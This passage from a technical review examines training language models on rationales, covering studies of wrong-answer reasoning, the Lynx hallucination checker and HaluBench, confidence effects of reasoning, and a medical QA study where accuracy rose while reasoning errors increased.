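The paper also suggests that explanations reduce overconfident shortcuts, based on estimates of entropy (how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens) after each of Mistral's 32 layers. The models trained with explanations were less certain in layers 26 to 31, then slightly more certain at the last layer in 16 of 18 comparisons. The extra certainty at the end is good only if the answers are right more often, which entropy doesn't measure. Wadhwa and colleagues found nearly the reverse in GPT-2, which settled on its answer at an earlier layer when trained on rationales. It seems premature to draw conclusions about calibration from either pattern.

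### Reasoning that ends in a wrong answer

In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained models on coherent reasoning that led to wrong answers. They had Qwen3-4B write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 maths problems, then used a program to check the final answers, which were correct in 22,222 solutions and incorrect in 25,778. They fine-tuned one copy of each student model on the correct solutions and another on the incorrect ones. This is rationale-first training because the students write out a solution, averaging about 1,300 tokens, before answering.

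The table shows average accuracy with the standard loss. "Maths" covers five tests, and "other" covers one test each of general knowledge, graduate-level science and programming.

| Student | Maths: untrained | Maths: correct solutions | Maths: wrong solutions | Other: untrained | Other: correct solutions | Other: wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.9 | 26.5 | 25.9 | 17.1 | 23.5 | 23.9 |
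| Qwen3-4B | 19.1 | 42.8 | 43.2 | 27.4 | 37.3 | 38.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1 | 39.2 | 38.0 | 23.7 | 34.7 | 34.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5 | 29.2 | 26.7 | 25.7 | 32.2 | 31.3 |

Students trained only on wrong solutions gained 94.7% as much maths accuracy as students trained on correct ones, averaged over the four students and two versions of the loss. The lowest figure was 79%, for Llama with the standard loss. Outside maths, scores after the two kinds of training were usually within about a point of each other, and two of the four students scored higher after training on wrong solutions. The pattern held when the students trained on science questions instead, and when the teacher came from another model family, Gemma3-12B.

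Yu and colleagues' explanation, the Behavioral Hypothesis, is that students mainly learn how to work through a problem (breaking it up, chaining steps, keeping going) and apply this to knowledge they already have. On this view, a wrong solution can demonstrate the process just as well as a correct one. In one of their examples, the problem is to multiply 8/4 by 12/8 by 16/12 and so on up to 2008/2004. The wrong solution correctly cancels nearly everything but gets 503/2 instead of 502 because it starts counting at 2 instead of 1.

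Qwen3-4B saw only wrong solutions to some problems in training, yet it improved by 21.5 points on those problems, nearly as much as the 23.3 points that correct solutions gave. If it had memorised the answers in its training data, it would have got worse. In another experiment, larger students trained on a few hundred problems that they could already solve at least seven times out of eight gained about as much as they did from 3,000 random problems, so new facts can't explain much of the improvement.

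However, part of the gain may have little to do with reasoning. The science test, GPQA-Diamond, has four options per question, so guessing scores 25% on average. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B scored 14.4% and Qwen3-4B scored 16.2%. Scores that far below chance suggest that the models often failed to produce an answer the grader could read. Learning to end a solution with a clearly marked answer would fix that, and models can learn this even from wrong solutions.

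The comparison also leaves out label-only training, so it shows that wrong solutions are nearly as good as right ones but not whether either is better than no solution. Hard problems produce more wrong solutions than easy ones, so the student models given wrong solutions probably trained on harder problems, which may have offset some of the damage.

### How wrong the reasoning can be

The teacher in this experiment was competent, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that many of its wrong solutions are "near-correct". Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had already studied deeper errors in *Shape of Thought*. They had a larger model write maths solutions that were flawed throughout, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed these in increasing amounts with solutions that reached the right answer. They trained Gemma-2-2B on the mixtures and tested it on 500 competition problems.

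| Training solutions | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| All with correct answers | 23% |
| 25% flawed throughout | 18% |
| 50% flawed throughout | 14% |
| 75% flawed throughout | 12% |
| 100% flawed throughout | 8% |
| Ordinary solutions with wrong answers | 19% |

The untrained model scored 12% without examples in its prompt, so training only on nonsense mathematics made it worse. Training on ordinary wrong solutions improved it somewhat, about as much as training on a mixture in which a quarter of the solutions were flawed throughout.

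The effect of wrong rationales also depends on the task. In Countdown, the student must combine three or four numbers with basic arithmetic to reach an exact target. Students trained on wrong solutions got 16 to 21% accuracy, compared with 34 to 38% for those trained on correct ones. A single mistake makes a Countdown answer wrong, and there is little method to learn beyond doing the arithmetic correctly.

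Chandra and colleagues also read ten solutions of each kind. Six of the ten wrong-answer solutions from their Gemma teacher had only minor problems, while four of the ten with correct answers were fundamentally flawed. One of those four double-counted some of the ways to choose four courses from a list and got the right total by luck. These samples are small, but lucky answers like this should be much rarer in maths than in yes/no questions.

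### Wrong reasoning about a passage

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, ran the experiment closest to reading comprehension. They did the reverse of Yu and colleagues' experiment, pairing deliberately wrong reasoning with the correct answer. In one example from their main dataset, CoTemp QA, the passage lists ten jobs and memberships of Morus Hasratyan, with dates, and the question asks who else employed him while he worked at Haigazian University. The correct rationale gives the question type ("during") and the relevant fact, that he worked for the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. The wrong rationale gives a different type and a different fact, but both targets end with the correct answer, the museum.

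The experiments also used MARCO, which contains real search queries with web passages, and bAbI, which tests simple deductions from a few sentences. The figures are accuracy percentages.

| Dataset | Student | Label-only | Correct rationale | Wrong rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
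| MARCO | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| | Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| bAbI | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| | Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

The last two columns show no clear pattern. Wrong rationales beat correct ones in three of the seven rows and did worse in the other four. Label-only training beat correct rationales in five rows, a clearer result that agrees with what Xu and colleagues and Shi and colleagues found on passages. The largest exception is Qwen3-1.7B on MARCO, where the label-only score is 3.4%, so low that the cause is probably something other than poor reading ability.

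The wrong rationales may also have been less wrong than intended. On CoTemp QA, the small students trained on them still named the right fact 57% and 74% of the time. On bAbI, the students never named the right fact. There, Llama scored eight points lower when trained on wrong rationales than on correct ones, while Qwen scored less than one point higher, a difference of three questions out of 376.

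The students' rationales are arguably more worrying than their scores. When asked about Hasratyan, the Llama student trained on wrong rationales wrote that the relevant fact was his job at the Royal Air Force College Cranwell in February 1959, then correctly answered with the History Museum of Armenia. Bhambri and colleagues found no significant link between whether these students' rationales were correct and whether their answers were. The students had learned to get the answer from the passage and write something unrelated before it, which scoring only the answers would not reveal.

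### Do the two results agree?

Random words and wrong solutions both did better than expected, but the two results need different explanations, so they don't show that the content of a rationale hardly matters. The Behavioral Hypothesis can't explain why random words helped the conversation raters, because random words contain no reasoning to imitate. Regularisation can't explain how a student goes from 7% to 26% in maths, because those students gain by writing a solution at test time and using it, and random words would be of little use for that.

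More likely, the position of the rationale determines how much of it can be nonsense without harming the model. Text after the answer only affects the weights during training, so much of it can be noise. The model relies on text before the answer to reach that answer, so this text must be coherent, even if a detail is wrong. Wadhwa and colleagues' results with shuffled rationales fit this explanation, since the shuffled text was nearly harmless after the answer but very harmful before it.

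On the passage questions, the student models wrote wrong rationales first and still answered well. The answer to a short passage question is easy to find without any working, so a student can learn to ignore the rationale it has just written, but it can't do this on a long maths problem.

### Filtering teacher rationales

The maths experiments suggest that discarding a teacher's rationales when their answers are wrong helps less than people assume, and can even do harm when data is scarce. With only 512 correct solutions, adding five wrong ones for each correct one raised the score of Yu and colleagues' smallest student from 20.4% to 26.4%, although that student also had six times as much training data. The gain shrank as the number of correct solutions grew.

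Filtering out solutions with wrong answers also changes which problems remain. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), only 421 of 1,000 solutions had correct answers, and keeping just those removed mainly long solutions to difficult problems. The standard deviation of solution length fell from about 36,000 tokens to about 8,000. Zelikman and colleagues' answer filter had the same bias against hard questions.

These results don't justify dropping the filter for yes/no questions. In a wrong maths solution of 1,300 tokens, only a few tokens state the wrong answer, and different wrong solutions usually reach different answers, so the student has no single wrong answer to learn. A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so training only on wrong answers would amount to training on reversed labels, and a student that learned them well would get nearly every question wrong. If the teacher is right 90% of the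 time, skipping the filter mislabels one training example in ten.

A wrong short rationale also gives the student fewer sound steps to learn from than a wrong long one. If a 60-token rationale about the San Jose Sharks misreads the 2016 final as a win, the misreading is most of the argument.

So the filter is worth keeping as a check on the label, but it is a poor check on the reasoning, as *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) also argues for maths. An unsound rationale probably reduces accuracy little if the answer comes first and nobody reads the rationale. If people will read the rationales, the rationales themselves need checking, because a job from 1959 doesn't explain who employed Hasratyan in 1965. Questions that the teacher gets wrong can stay in the training set with the dataset's label and no rationale, since Narang and colleagues showed that one model can train on examples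 with and without explanations together.

### The untested step to yes/no verdicts

The random-word experiment tested rating prediction, and the wrong-solution experiments mostly tested mathematics. Yu and colleagues also used SuperGLUE, a suite of language tasks that includes BoolQ and MultiRC. Their smaller model scored 18.0% after training on correct science solutions and 18.3% after training on wrong ones, while the larger model scored 29.1% and 29.8%. Most tasks in the suite have two possible answers, so random guessing would beat all four scores, and they are not evidence about reading. Two of the eleven bAbI categories that Bhambri and colleagues used, on positions and sizes, have yes/no answers, but the results combine all eleven.

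A direct test would take little compute. It would train the same student on yes/no questions about passages with four targets: the verdict alone, the verdict followed by a real rationale, the verdict followed by random words, and the verdict followed by a coherent rationale that misreads the passage. Each version would need its own learning rate, and the test would have to measure ECE as well as accuracy, because regularisation should affect calibration first.

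Earlier results suggest that training on random words after the answer would improve accuracy little, if at all. On BoolQ, Xu and colleagues added a rationale loss, which works much like training on text after the answer, and accuracy barely rose. In Shi and colleagues' Chinese reading tasks, real rationales after the answer lowered accuracy, so random words would have to do better than real rationales to help.

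## A document-checking model trained on GPT-4o's reasoning

Many chatbots answer questions from a company's own documents. In this design, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software retrieves passages that look relevant and a language model writes an answer from them. The model sometimes hallucinates, adding claims that the passages don't support. To catch these claims, developers can run a second model that reads the passages, the question and the answer, and decides whether the passages support the answer.

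That decision is a yes/no question about a supplied text, so checkers are closer to yes/no reading comprehension than most of the tasks covered so far. Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues (2024) trained Lynx, a checker that writes its reasoning before its verdict, which is PASS if the document supports the answer and FAIL if it doesn't. They fine-tuned versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters from Meta's Llama-3-Instruct models.

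The model judges an answer only by whether the document supports it, regardless of whether the answer is true.

### Lynx's training examples

The training set has 2,400 examples, 600 from each of four question-answering datasets. Half of the examples contain altered answers. To make these, the researchers gave GPT-4o the question, the correct answer and the supporting text, and asked it to change the answer subtly so that it was wrong but still plausible.

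One altered answer in the test set is about an American football game between the Rams and the Chiefs. In the passage, the Chiefs' kicker made a 42-yard field goal and the Rams' kicker made a 41-yard one. The question is which team scored the longest field goal, and the altered answer is "Rams". To catch the error, the checker has to find both kicks and compare them.

GPT-4o also wrote the rationales, and each prompt gave it the correct verdict. For an unaltered answer, the prompt told it to explain why the answer was faithful. For an altered answer, the prompt included the original answer and a description of the change, and told it to explain why the altered answer was unfaithful without mentioning the original or the description. The student model therefore learns from explanations of errors that were already identified for GPT-4o, but at test time it has to find the errors itself.

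The training target is a JSON record with two fields. The first, "REASONING", holds the rationale as bullet points, and the second, "SCORE", holds PASS or FAIL, so the model learns to write its rationale before its answer.

Ravi and colleagues trained Lynx very lightly, with three passes through the data at a batch size of 256. If the batch size counts examples, the model received only about 28 updates, and the learning rate, which was meant to rise over the first 100 steps, was still rising when training ended. So Lynx probably relies heavily on reasoning that Llama-3 could already do.

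### HaluBench

HaluBench, built to test Lynx, has about 15,000 examples from six sources. Two-thirds come from HaluEval, which has general questions about Wikipedia text. Four sources supply 1,000 examples each: DROP (counting and arithmetic over paragraphs), FinanceBench (company filings), and CovidQA and PubMedQA (medical research). GPT-4o altered half of the answers in these four, using the same method as for the training set. The last 900 examples come from RAGTruth, a collection of real language-model output in which people marked the hallucinations, and only 160 of them contain one.

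Experts checked 200 examples from the four altered datasets and agreed with the labels 94% of the time. The table shows each model's accuracy. Every model received the same prompt, which asked for reasoning before the verdict.

| Dataset | Llama-3-8B | Lynx-8B | Llama-3-70B | Lynx-70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 83.1 | 85.7 | 87.0 | 88.4 | 87.9 |
| RAGTruth | 80.0 | 80.0 | 83.8 | 80.2 | 84.3 |
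| FinanceBench | 55.0 | 72.5 | 72.7 | 81.4 | 85.3 |
| DROP | 58.2 | 77.8 | 69.4 | 86.4 | 84.3 |
| CovidQA | 75.2 | 96.3 | 85.0 | 97.5 | 95.0 |
| PubMedQA | 70.7 | 85.2 | 82.6 | 90.4 | 82.1 |
| Average | 70.4 | 82.9 | 80.1 | 87.4 | 86.5 |

Fine-tuning raised average accuracy by 12.5 points for the small model and 7.3 for the large one. Lynx-70B beat GPT-4o, its teacher, by 0.9 points. That lead comes mostly from PubMedQA, where the altered answers were generated with the same GPT-4o prompt that produced Lynx's training data. Lynx had therefore been trained on this kind of error, unlike GPT-4o used as a judge.

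Scores rose by 8 to 21 points on FinanceBench, DROP, CovidQA and PubMedQA, but by only 1 to 3 points on HaluEval and not at all on RAGTruth. The paper's introduction names the first four as the sources of the training data, but its methods section lists RAGTruth in place of FinanceBench. The introduction seems to be right, since scores improved on FinanceBench and not on RAGTruth. When the researchers later added 2,000 RAGTruth examples to the training data, the 70B model's score on RAGTruth rose from 80.2% to 85.8%, which also suggests that the original data didn't include RAGTruth.

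A checker that always answers PASS would score 82.2% on RAGTruth, more than either version of Lynx. RAGTruth is also the only one of the six sources whose errors were all made accidentally by language models doing ordinary tasks, the kind of error a checker would encounter in practice.

Ravi and colleagues did not train a version of Lynx on PASS/FAIL labels alone, so their results can't show whether the rationales improved accuracy. They compare Lynx with untuned models, and its gain over Llama-3 can include anything it learned from 2,400 labelled examples, such as what counts as unsupported, how GPT-4o tends to alter an answer, and the output format. In an extreme case, Llama-2-13B scored 3.3% before fine-tuning, because it didn't produce readable verdicts, and 77.8% afterwards. The paper's argument for training on rationales is that they make the score easier to interpret, which is a separate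 benefit from accuracy.

### Tests by other groups

In *From Detection to Diagnosis*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a later release of Lynx-8B on the same six datasets and a set of news summaries. They used macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for PASS and FAIL so that both classes count equally, even if one is rare. Lynx scored 97.7 on CovidQA and 88.4 on PubMedQA but only 64.8 on DROP and 60.3 on RAGTruth. It averaged 77.3, while OpenAI's o4-mini, a general reasoning model with no special training for this task, averaged 82.6.

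In *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG*, Sardana (2025) found widespread labelling errors in RAGTruth and in HaluEval, which makes up two-thirds of HaluBench, and left both out of a comparison of checkers. Lynx had trained on four of the six remaining datasets, so Sardana tested it only on the other two, one on financial reports and one of simplified explanations. Other methods did better than Lynx on both, including, on the financial reports, simply asking GPT-4o-mini to rate the answer. However, the study's code is in the repository of Cleanlab, a company whose own product came first or close to first on every dataset.

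The most practical test is in *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026), which describes a research prototype of a medical question-answering assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. No clinic has used it yet. Ren gave three language models the correct guideline passages for 2,989 questions, under three prompts, and ran Lynx-70B on all the answers. GPT-5 then re-read every answer that Lynx had failed and sorted the failures by cause.

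Many of Lynx's alarms were false. It often flagged incomplete answers and refusals, though neither adds an unsupported claim. Ren reports that Lynx's precision, the share of its alarms that were genuine, was 0.36 to 0.57, but the counts in the same paper imply higher figures, from 0.47 to about 0.9 depending on the model and prompt. Lynx probably saw few refusals in training, since its examples were mostly correct answers and altered copies of them.

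Even a good checker can have low precision when hallucinations are rare. For the assistant's chosen model with its original prompt, Lynx raised 169 alarms, of which 79 were genuine and 90 were false. The false alarms were only 3% of the about 2,900 sound answers, but they outnumbered the genuine ones because there were so few hallucinations to catch. On HaluBench, where about half of the answers are bad, the same checker would look very precise.

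### Recall when false alarms are rare

When most answers are faithful, a useful checker must have a very low false-positive rate (FPR), the share of faithful answers that it flags as hallucinations. The standard measure is recall at a fixed FPR. For an FPR of 1%, the threshold on the checker's probability of FAIL is set so that at most 1% of faithful answers score above it, and recall is the share of hallucinated answers that score above the same threshold.

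Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, applied this measure to Lynx with reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, the model wrote its rationale, and the researchers then read the probabilities of PASS and FAIL as the next token. With reasoning off, they asked for only the verdict and read the same two probabilities immediately. They rescaled the two probabilities to add up to 1.

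At the usual threshold of 0.5, Lynx-8B with reasoning caught 82.9% of hallucinations but also flagged 17.3% of faithful answers. If 5% of a chatbot's answers contained hallucinations, Lynx would raise about 415 correct alarms and 1,640 false ones per 10,000 answers. The table shows Lynx-8B's results under stricter limits (all figures are percentages).

| Dataset | Accuracy, reasoning on | Accuracy, off | Recall at 1% FPR, on | Recall at 1% FPR, off | Recall at 3% FPR, on | Recall at 3% FPR, off |
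|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 84.2 | 72.8 | 43.5 | 55.6 | 60.6 | 63.2 |
| RAGTruth | 85.7 | 88.0 | 6.9 | 30.6 | 27.5 | 45.0 |
| DROP | 65.7 | 51.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 12.4 | 7.0 |
| FinanceBench | 69.9 | 53.9 | 5.0 | 7.8 | 12.8 | 11.0 |
| CovidQA | 95.7 | 91.3 | 57.4 | 68.8 | 93.6 | 75.0 |
| PubMedQA | 86.7 | 68.3 | 20.6 | 28.0 | 40.8 | 37.2 |
| Weighted average | 83.0 | 71.9 | 35.4 | 46.5 | 53.0 | 53.8 |

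Reasoning raised average accuracy by 11 points but lowered recall at a 1% false positive rate by 11 points, with drops on all six datasets. At a 3% false positive rate, average recall was nearly the same with and without reasoning. At 15%, it was 77.9% with reasoning and 71.6% without.

At a 3% false-positive rate, the effect of reasoning depends on the dataset. On DROP, reasoning raised Lynx-8B's recall from 35 of 500 hallucinations to 62, so it still missed about seven in eight. Without reasoning, its accuracy there was close to chance. A checker can hardly compare two field goals or count touchdowns without working through the numbers.

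On RAGTruth, reasoning reduced the number of hallucinations the model caught from 72 of 160 to 44, and slightly lowered its accuracy. This is likely because RAGTruth's hallucinations are mostly claims that aren't in the passage. The model may detect these on a first reading and then reason its way to the wrong verdict, but Chegini and colleagues did not look into the cause.

Lynx-70B showed the same pattern with a smaller gap. Its average recall at 1% FPR was 52.7% with reasoning and 56.0% without. On RAGTruth at 3% FPR, reasoning cut its recall from 26.9% to 10.6%, but on DROP it raised recall from 16.4% to 28.2%. These averages are a little unreliable because most of the model's FinanceBench figures are identical to those of Lynx-8B, which looks like a copying error.

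The figures at a 1% false-alarm rate rest on very few examples. Four of the datasets have 500 faithful answers each, so the threshold depends on the five highest-scoring ones. Labelling errors can also distort the results. HaluEval has about 5,000 faithful answers, so the limit allows about 50 false alarms. If 100 of those answers were really mislabelled hallucinations, a perfect checker would score them as high as the other hallucinations. Keeping all but 50 of them below the threshold would make it miss about half of the correctly labelled hallucinations too. A better checker can therefore look worse on this measure. Sardana's complaint concerned HaluEval, which supplies two-thirds of the weight in the average. Still, reasoning also lowered recall on the other five datasets and on most of the safety datasets that Chegini and colleagues tested, so labelling errors in HaluEval are unlikely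 to explain the whole effect.

### How a rationale inflates confidence

To see where the confidence comes from, Chegini and colleagues stopped the rationale after each token, added the start of the verdict field, and read the probability of each verdict. In one example, an untuned Llama-3-8B had to decide whether a user's message to a chatbot was safe. The message was safe, but the model's probability for "unsafe" rose from 9% at the start of the rationale to 99% by the end.

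They then averaged these curves over all the false alarms in several settings, including hallucination detection with the untuned Llama-3-8B. In each setting, the average probability of the wrong verdict rose steadily over the rationale and ended close to 1. They did not plot the curve for Lynx.

Some of the rise is expected because the curves include only false alarms, where the final probability had to be above 0.5. But this selection doesn't explain why the curves end near certainty, since a final probability of 0.6 would also have counted as a false alarm.

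A plausible explanation is that the model reads its own earlier sentences as part of its input. If it misreads a figure in the second bullet point, it builds on the misreading in the third, and by the end several statements support the same verdict. The model then only has to produce a verdict token that agrees with them. This would fit the misreadings that Shi and colleagues found in their Chinese reading tasks.

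Reasoning reduced the number of false alarms from the untuned Llama-3-8B on the safety data. Without reasoning, the model wrongly flagged 1,095 safe texts. Reasoning corrected 705 of these errors and introduced 63 new ones, leaving 453. But the remaining false alarms are hard to tell apart from correct alarms. In a version of Llama-3-8B fine-tuned for safety, most scores with reasoning were below 0.1 or above 0.9, even for wrong answers. Without reasoning, many were between 0.3 and 0.7.

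A strict threshold works only if the scores rank the most suspicious answers, and extreme scores lose that ranking. If reasoning pushed all of Lynx-8B's scores to exactly 0 or 1, the checker would flag 17.3% of faithful answers and 82.9% of hallucinations, all with the same score. The only way to cut the false alarm rate to 1% would be to keep a random one in seventeen of the flagged answers, which would leave a recall of 4.8%. The actual recall at that rate is 35.4%, so the scores near 1 still carry some information about which verdicts are right.

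ECE can miss this problem completely because it averages over all answers. Zhu and colleagues' ECE gains came from vote shares, whereas Lynx's score comes from the verdict token after a single rationale. Averaging over many rationales might restore some of the ranking, but Chegini and colleagues did not test this.

### Asking the model how sure it is

A developer could ask the model to state its confidence as a number instead of using token probabilities. Chegini and colleagues compared the two methods on QwQ-32B, an open model from the Qwen team that reasons by default. They asked it for a verdict and a confidence from 0 to 100, then calculated recall at a 1% false positive rate from the stated number and from the probability of the verdict token. They tested it on nine sets of safe and unsafe text and no hallucination data, so their results are less closely related to reading comprehension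 than the Lynx results.

| Source of the score | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the verdict token | 30.6 | 16.8 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 10.0 | 15.5 |

Token probabilities worked better than stated confidence both with and without reasoning. Reasoning lowered recall by 14 points for token probabilities and raised it by 5.5 points for stated confidence, which left the two nearly equal. The advantage of token probabilities was therefore mostly limited to answers given without reasoning.

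On three of the nine datasets, recall from the stated confidence was zero in both modes. Stated confidence and token probability ranked the texts in a similar order, with rank correlations above 0.8 on average, but a model that states its confidence tends to reuse a few values. If it gives 100 to 3% of the safe texts, the only way to bring the false-positive rate down to 1% is to flag nothing, which makes recall zero. Token probabilities can take any value between 0 and 1, so they don't have this problem.

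Prompting QwQ-32B to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain raised its recall with reasoning from 21.5% to 40.1% on ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot messages. Recall was still better overall with reasoning off.

### Averaging the two modes

The remedy that worked best was to score each answer with and without reasoning and take the plain average. In an invented example, a checker fails two answers with a score of 0.99 after reasoning. One is a real hallucination that scored 0.80 without reasoning, and the other is a faithful answer that scored 0.30. Their averages are about 0.90 and 0.65, so a threshold can now separate them. The reasoning score still determines the result in most cases, and the score without reasoning breaks ties among answers that reasoning made look equally bad.

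Chegini and colleagues tested this on hallucination detection with QwQ-32B and a smaller model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, but not with Lynx. On CovidQA, QwQ-32B's recall at 1% FPR was 70.6% with reasoning, 26.6% without, and 79.2% when the scores from both modes were averaged. Reasoning helped a lot on this dataset because the model flagged only 2.4% of faithful answers at the ordinary threshold, and it made so few confident mistakes that the threshold could stay low.

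The paper reports that the averaged score matched or beat the better mode across the datasets, but the detailed results for safety classification are slightly less favorable. For five untuned models, recall at 1% FPR from the averaged score ranged from 3.1 points below the better mode to 1.3 points above it, and accuracy ranged from 1.0 point below to 1.4 above. Averaging therefore gets close to the better mode without the developer having to know in advance which one that is, but it beats both only occasionally. Once the model has written a rationale, the second score takes little extra compute, since it needs only one more pass.

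### Two separate comparisons

Switching reasoning on or off changes how a finished model is used. It doesn't show what training on rationales did to the model. For that, the untuned Llama-3-8B has to go next to Lynx-8B in the same mode. Chegini and colleagues tested both, with these accuracies:

| Dataset | Llama-3-8B, reasoning on | Lynx-8B, on | Llama-3-8B, reasoning off | Lynx-8B, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
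| HaluEval | 78.6 | 84.2 | 70.2 | 72.8 |
| RAGTruth | 77.8 | 85.7 | 81.8 | 88.0 |
| DROP | 53.3 | 65.7 | 52.2 | 51.0 |
| FinanceBench | 54.1 | 69.9 | 51.1 | 53.9 |
| CovidQA | 60.8 | 95.7 | 61.6 | 91.3 |
| PubMedQA | 65.2 | 86.7 | 60.6 | 68.3 |
| Weighted average | 73.1 | 83.0 | 67.2 | 71.9 |

Lynx improved by 9.9 points with reasoning on and 4.7 with it off. Recall at a 1% false positive rate rose from 20.9% to 35.4% with reasoning and from 29.0% to 46.5% without. The best checker at that strict limit was therefore a model trained to write rationales but run without them, much like the small students that did best when they answered first.

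Lynx's gains carried over to answers given without reasoning on some tasks but not others. On CovidQA, where the answer usually appears in the text, Lynx gained 30 points with reasoning off and came within five points of its score with reasoning on. On DROP and FinanceBench, which need calculation, it gained 12 to 16 points with reasoning and almost nothing without. Training an 8-billion-parameter model to write out calculations doesn't seem to teach it to do them in a single step.

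Liu and colleagues found the same split with a different training method. They used reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter checker from Qwen3-4B, rewarding it for correct verdicts, for finding the unsupported sentences and for keeping to the output format. They trained it only with reasoning on. With reasoning off, its macro F1 still rose from 73.6 to 82.8 on HaluEval and from 68.8 to 80.7 on PubMedQA, but it rose by only about a point on FinanceBench and fell by more than a point on DROP.

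Training on rationales doesn't always help both with reasoning on and with it off. When Chegini and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on about 128,000 safety examples with written reasoning, recall at 1% FPR rose from 31.8% to 40.0% with reasoning off but fell from 29.5% to 13.8% with reasoning on. Accuracy moved the other way, falling 3.1 points with reasoning off and rising 2.9 points with it on, so a developer who checked only accuracy with reasoning on would have missed the drop in recall.

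These gains come from the fine-tuning as a whole. Every Lynx target ends in PASS or FAIL, so the model was trained on 2,400 verdicts, and the same examples without rationales would have given it that training too. Given Xu and colleagues' BoolQ results, a label-only version of Lynx might do as well as Lynx on datasets like CovidQA and RAGTruth, but would probably do worse on DROP. Neither Ravi and colleagues nor Chegini and colleagues trained a label-only version. Lynx with reasoning off is a poor substitute, because Lynx was never trained to give a verdict without writing a rationale first.

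The size of the gain from fine-tuning also depends on the prompt. For the untuned Llama-3-8B on CovidQA, Ravi and colleagues report 75.2% and Chegini and colleagues report 60.8%, using the same data but slightly different instructions. Fine-tuning adds 21 points to the first baseline and 35 to the second.

Some newer checkers let the user choose whether to use reasoning. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.3, for example, gives yes/no scores with optional reasoning, according to *HalluGuard* (2025). Going by the Lynx results, reasoning is worth the extra time for documents full of figures. For ordinary prose under a tight limit on false alarms, scoring without reasoning is usually better as well as faster. Liu and colleagues' checker took about 1.8 times as long with reasoning on.

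## Medical question answering: better answers with worse reasoning

Ravi and colleagues trained Lynx to write rationales partly because a justification makes a verdict easier to interpret. That only helps if the justification is sound, which accuracy, ECE and recall don't measure. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) checked a small model's rationales for factual errors before and after training it on a stronger model's medical reasoning. The trained model answered more exam questions correctly and its confidence was better calibrated, but many more of its reasoning steps contained errors.

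### The teacher, the student and the exam

The questions come from MedQA, which is based on the United States medical licensing exam. Each describes a patient and offers four options. The teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote two rationales for each of 10,178 training questions. It first answered without seeing the key, and the researchers kept only rationales that reached the correct option. After five wrong answers in a row, they showed the teacher the correct option and asked for reasoning that led to it. These hinted rationales make up 870 of the 20,356 in the training set, or 4.3%.

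The main student, Qwen3-8B, learned to write the rationale and then the answer. Jiang and colleagues tested it on 1,273 held-out questions before and after training. They did not train a student on answers alone, so their results can't show how much of the accuracy gain came from the rationales.

The reasoning check used one rationale per question, split at its numbered steps, or at paragraph breaks if it had no numbers. A judge model, Kimi-K2.6, labelled each step correct, wrong or uncertain. It was given only the question, the options, the correct answer and that step, so that a persuasive overall argument couldn't affect the label. It was also instructed to ignore tone and confidence. A step counts as wrong if any claim in it is false, and the error rate excludes uncertain steps.

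On one question, both versions of the student chose the correct option and wrote a reasoning step about another option. The untrained version's step was correct, but the trained version's step confused an impaired ability to dilute urine with an impaired ability to concentrate it.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, single answer | 72.9 | 76.3 |
| Accuracy, majority of 64 answers | 74.7 | 84.1 |
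| ECE | 9.6 | 3.4 |
| Steps with a factual error | 30.6 | 50.3 |

The teacher's error rate on the same questions was 17.3%, so the student's error rate moved away from that of the model it was copying. Averaged by question, the rise was 16.1 percentage points.

The share of steps that were wrong rose proportionally more than the number of wrong steps, because the trained student wrote shorter rationales. By the judge's counts, wrong steps per rationale rose from 2.4 before training to 3.2 after, while correct steps fell from 5.6 to 3.2.

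### How far to trust the judge

Two clinical experts independently labelled 450 steps without knowing which model had written them. The error rate rose by about 13 points in both sets of labels, from 22.8% to 35.8% in one and from 23.7% to 36.6% in the other. These rates are well below the judge model's. The rise was about 8 points with each of two other judge models, and 14 points with one of them when its prompt didn't tell it to ignore tone.

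The rate still rose when the judge couldn't see the correct answer (from 28.8% to 46.2% on 500 questions), when the researchers rewrote each version's steps in the other's style, and when they split the text by sentence. The exact rates depend heavily on the judge, but the increase is hard to doubt.

### Where the better calibration came from

Majority voting added 1.8 points to the untrained student's accuracy and 7.8 points to the trained student's. Voting helps when a model's errors vary from sample to sample, so the untrained student probably repeated the same mistakes across samples.

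The correct option came second in the untrained student's vote on 196 questions. After training, it came first on 123 of them. On another 40 questions, it came first before training but not after.

The ECE presumably uses the share of the 64 votes as the confidence, so the gain in calibration may depend on sampling many rationales, as in Zhu and colleagues' experiment.

### Three possible culprits

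The hinted rationales, which made up 4.3% of the training data, are a plausible cause of the rise in step errors, since Lee and colleagues traced damage to rationales written towards a known answer. When Jiang and colleagues retrained the student without them and audited it on 500 questions, the rise was 11.8 points instead of 16.0, about a quarter smaller. Some of that difference may have another cause, because the hinted questions were also the hardest for the teacher, and the researchers trained each student only once.

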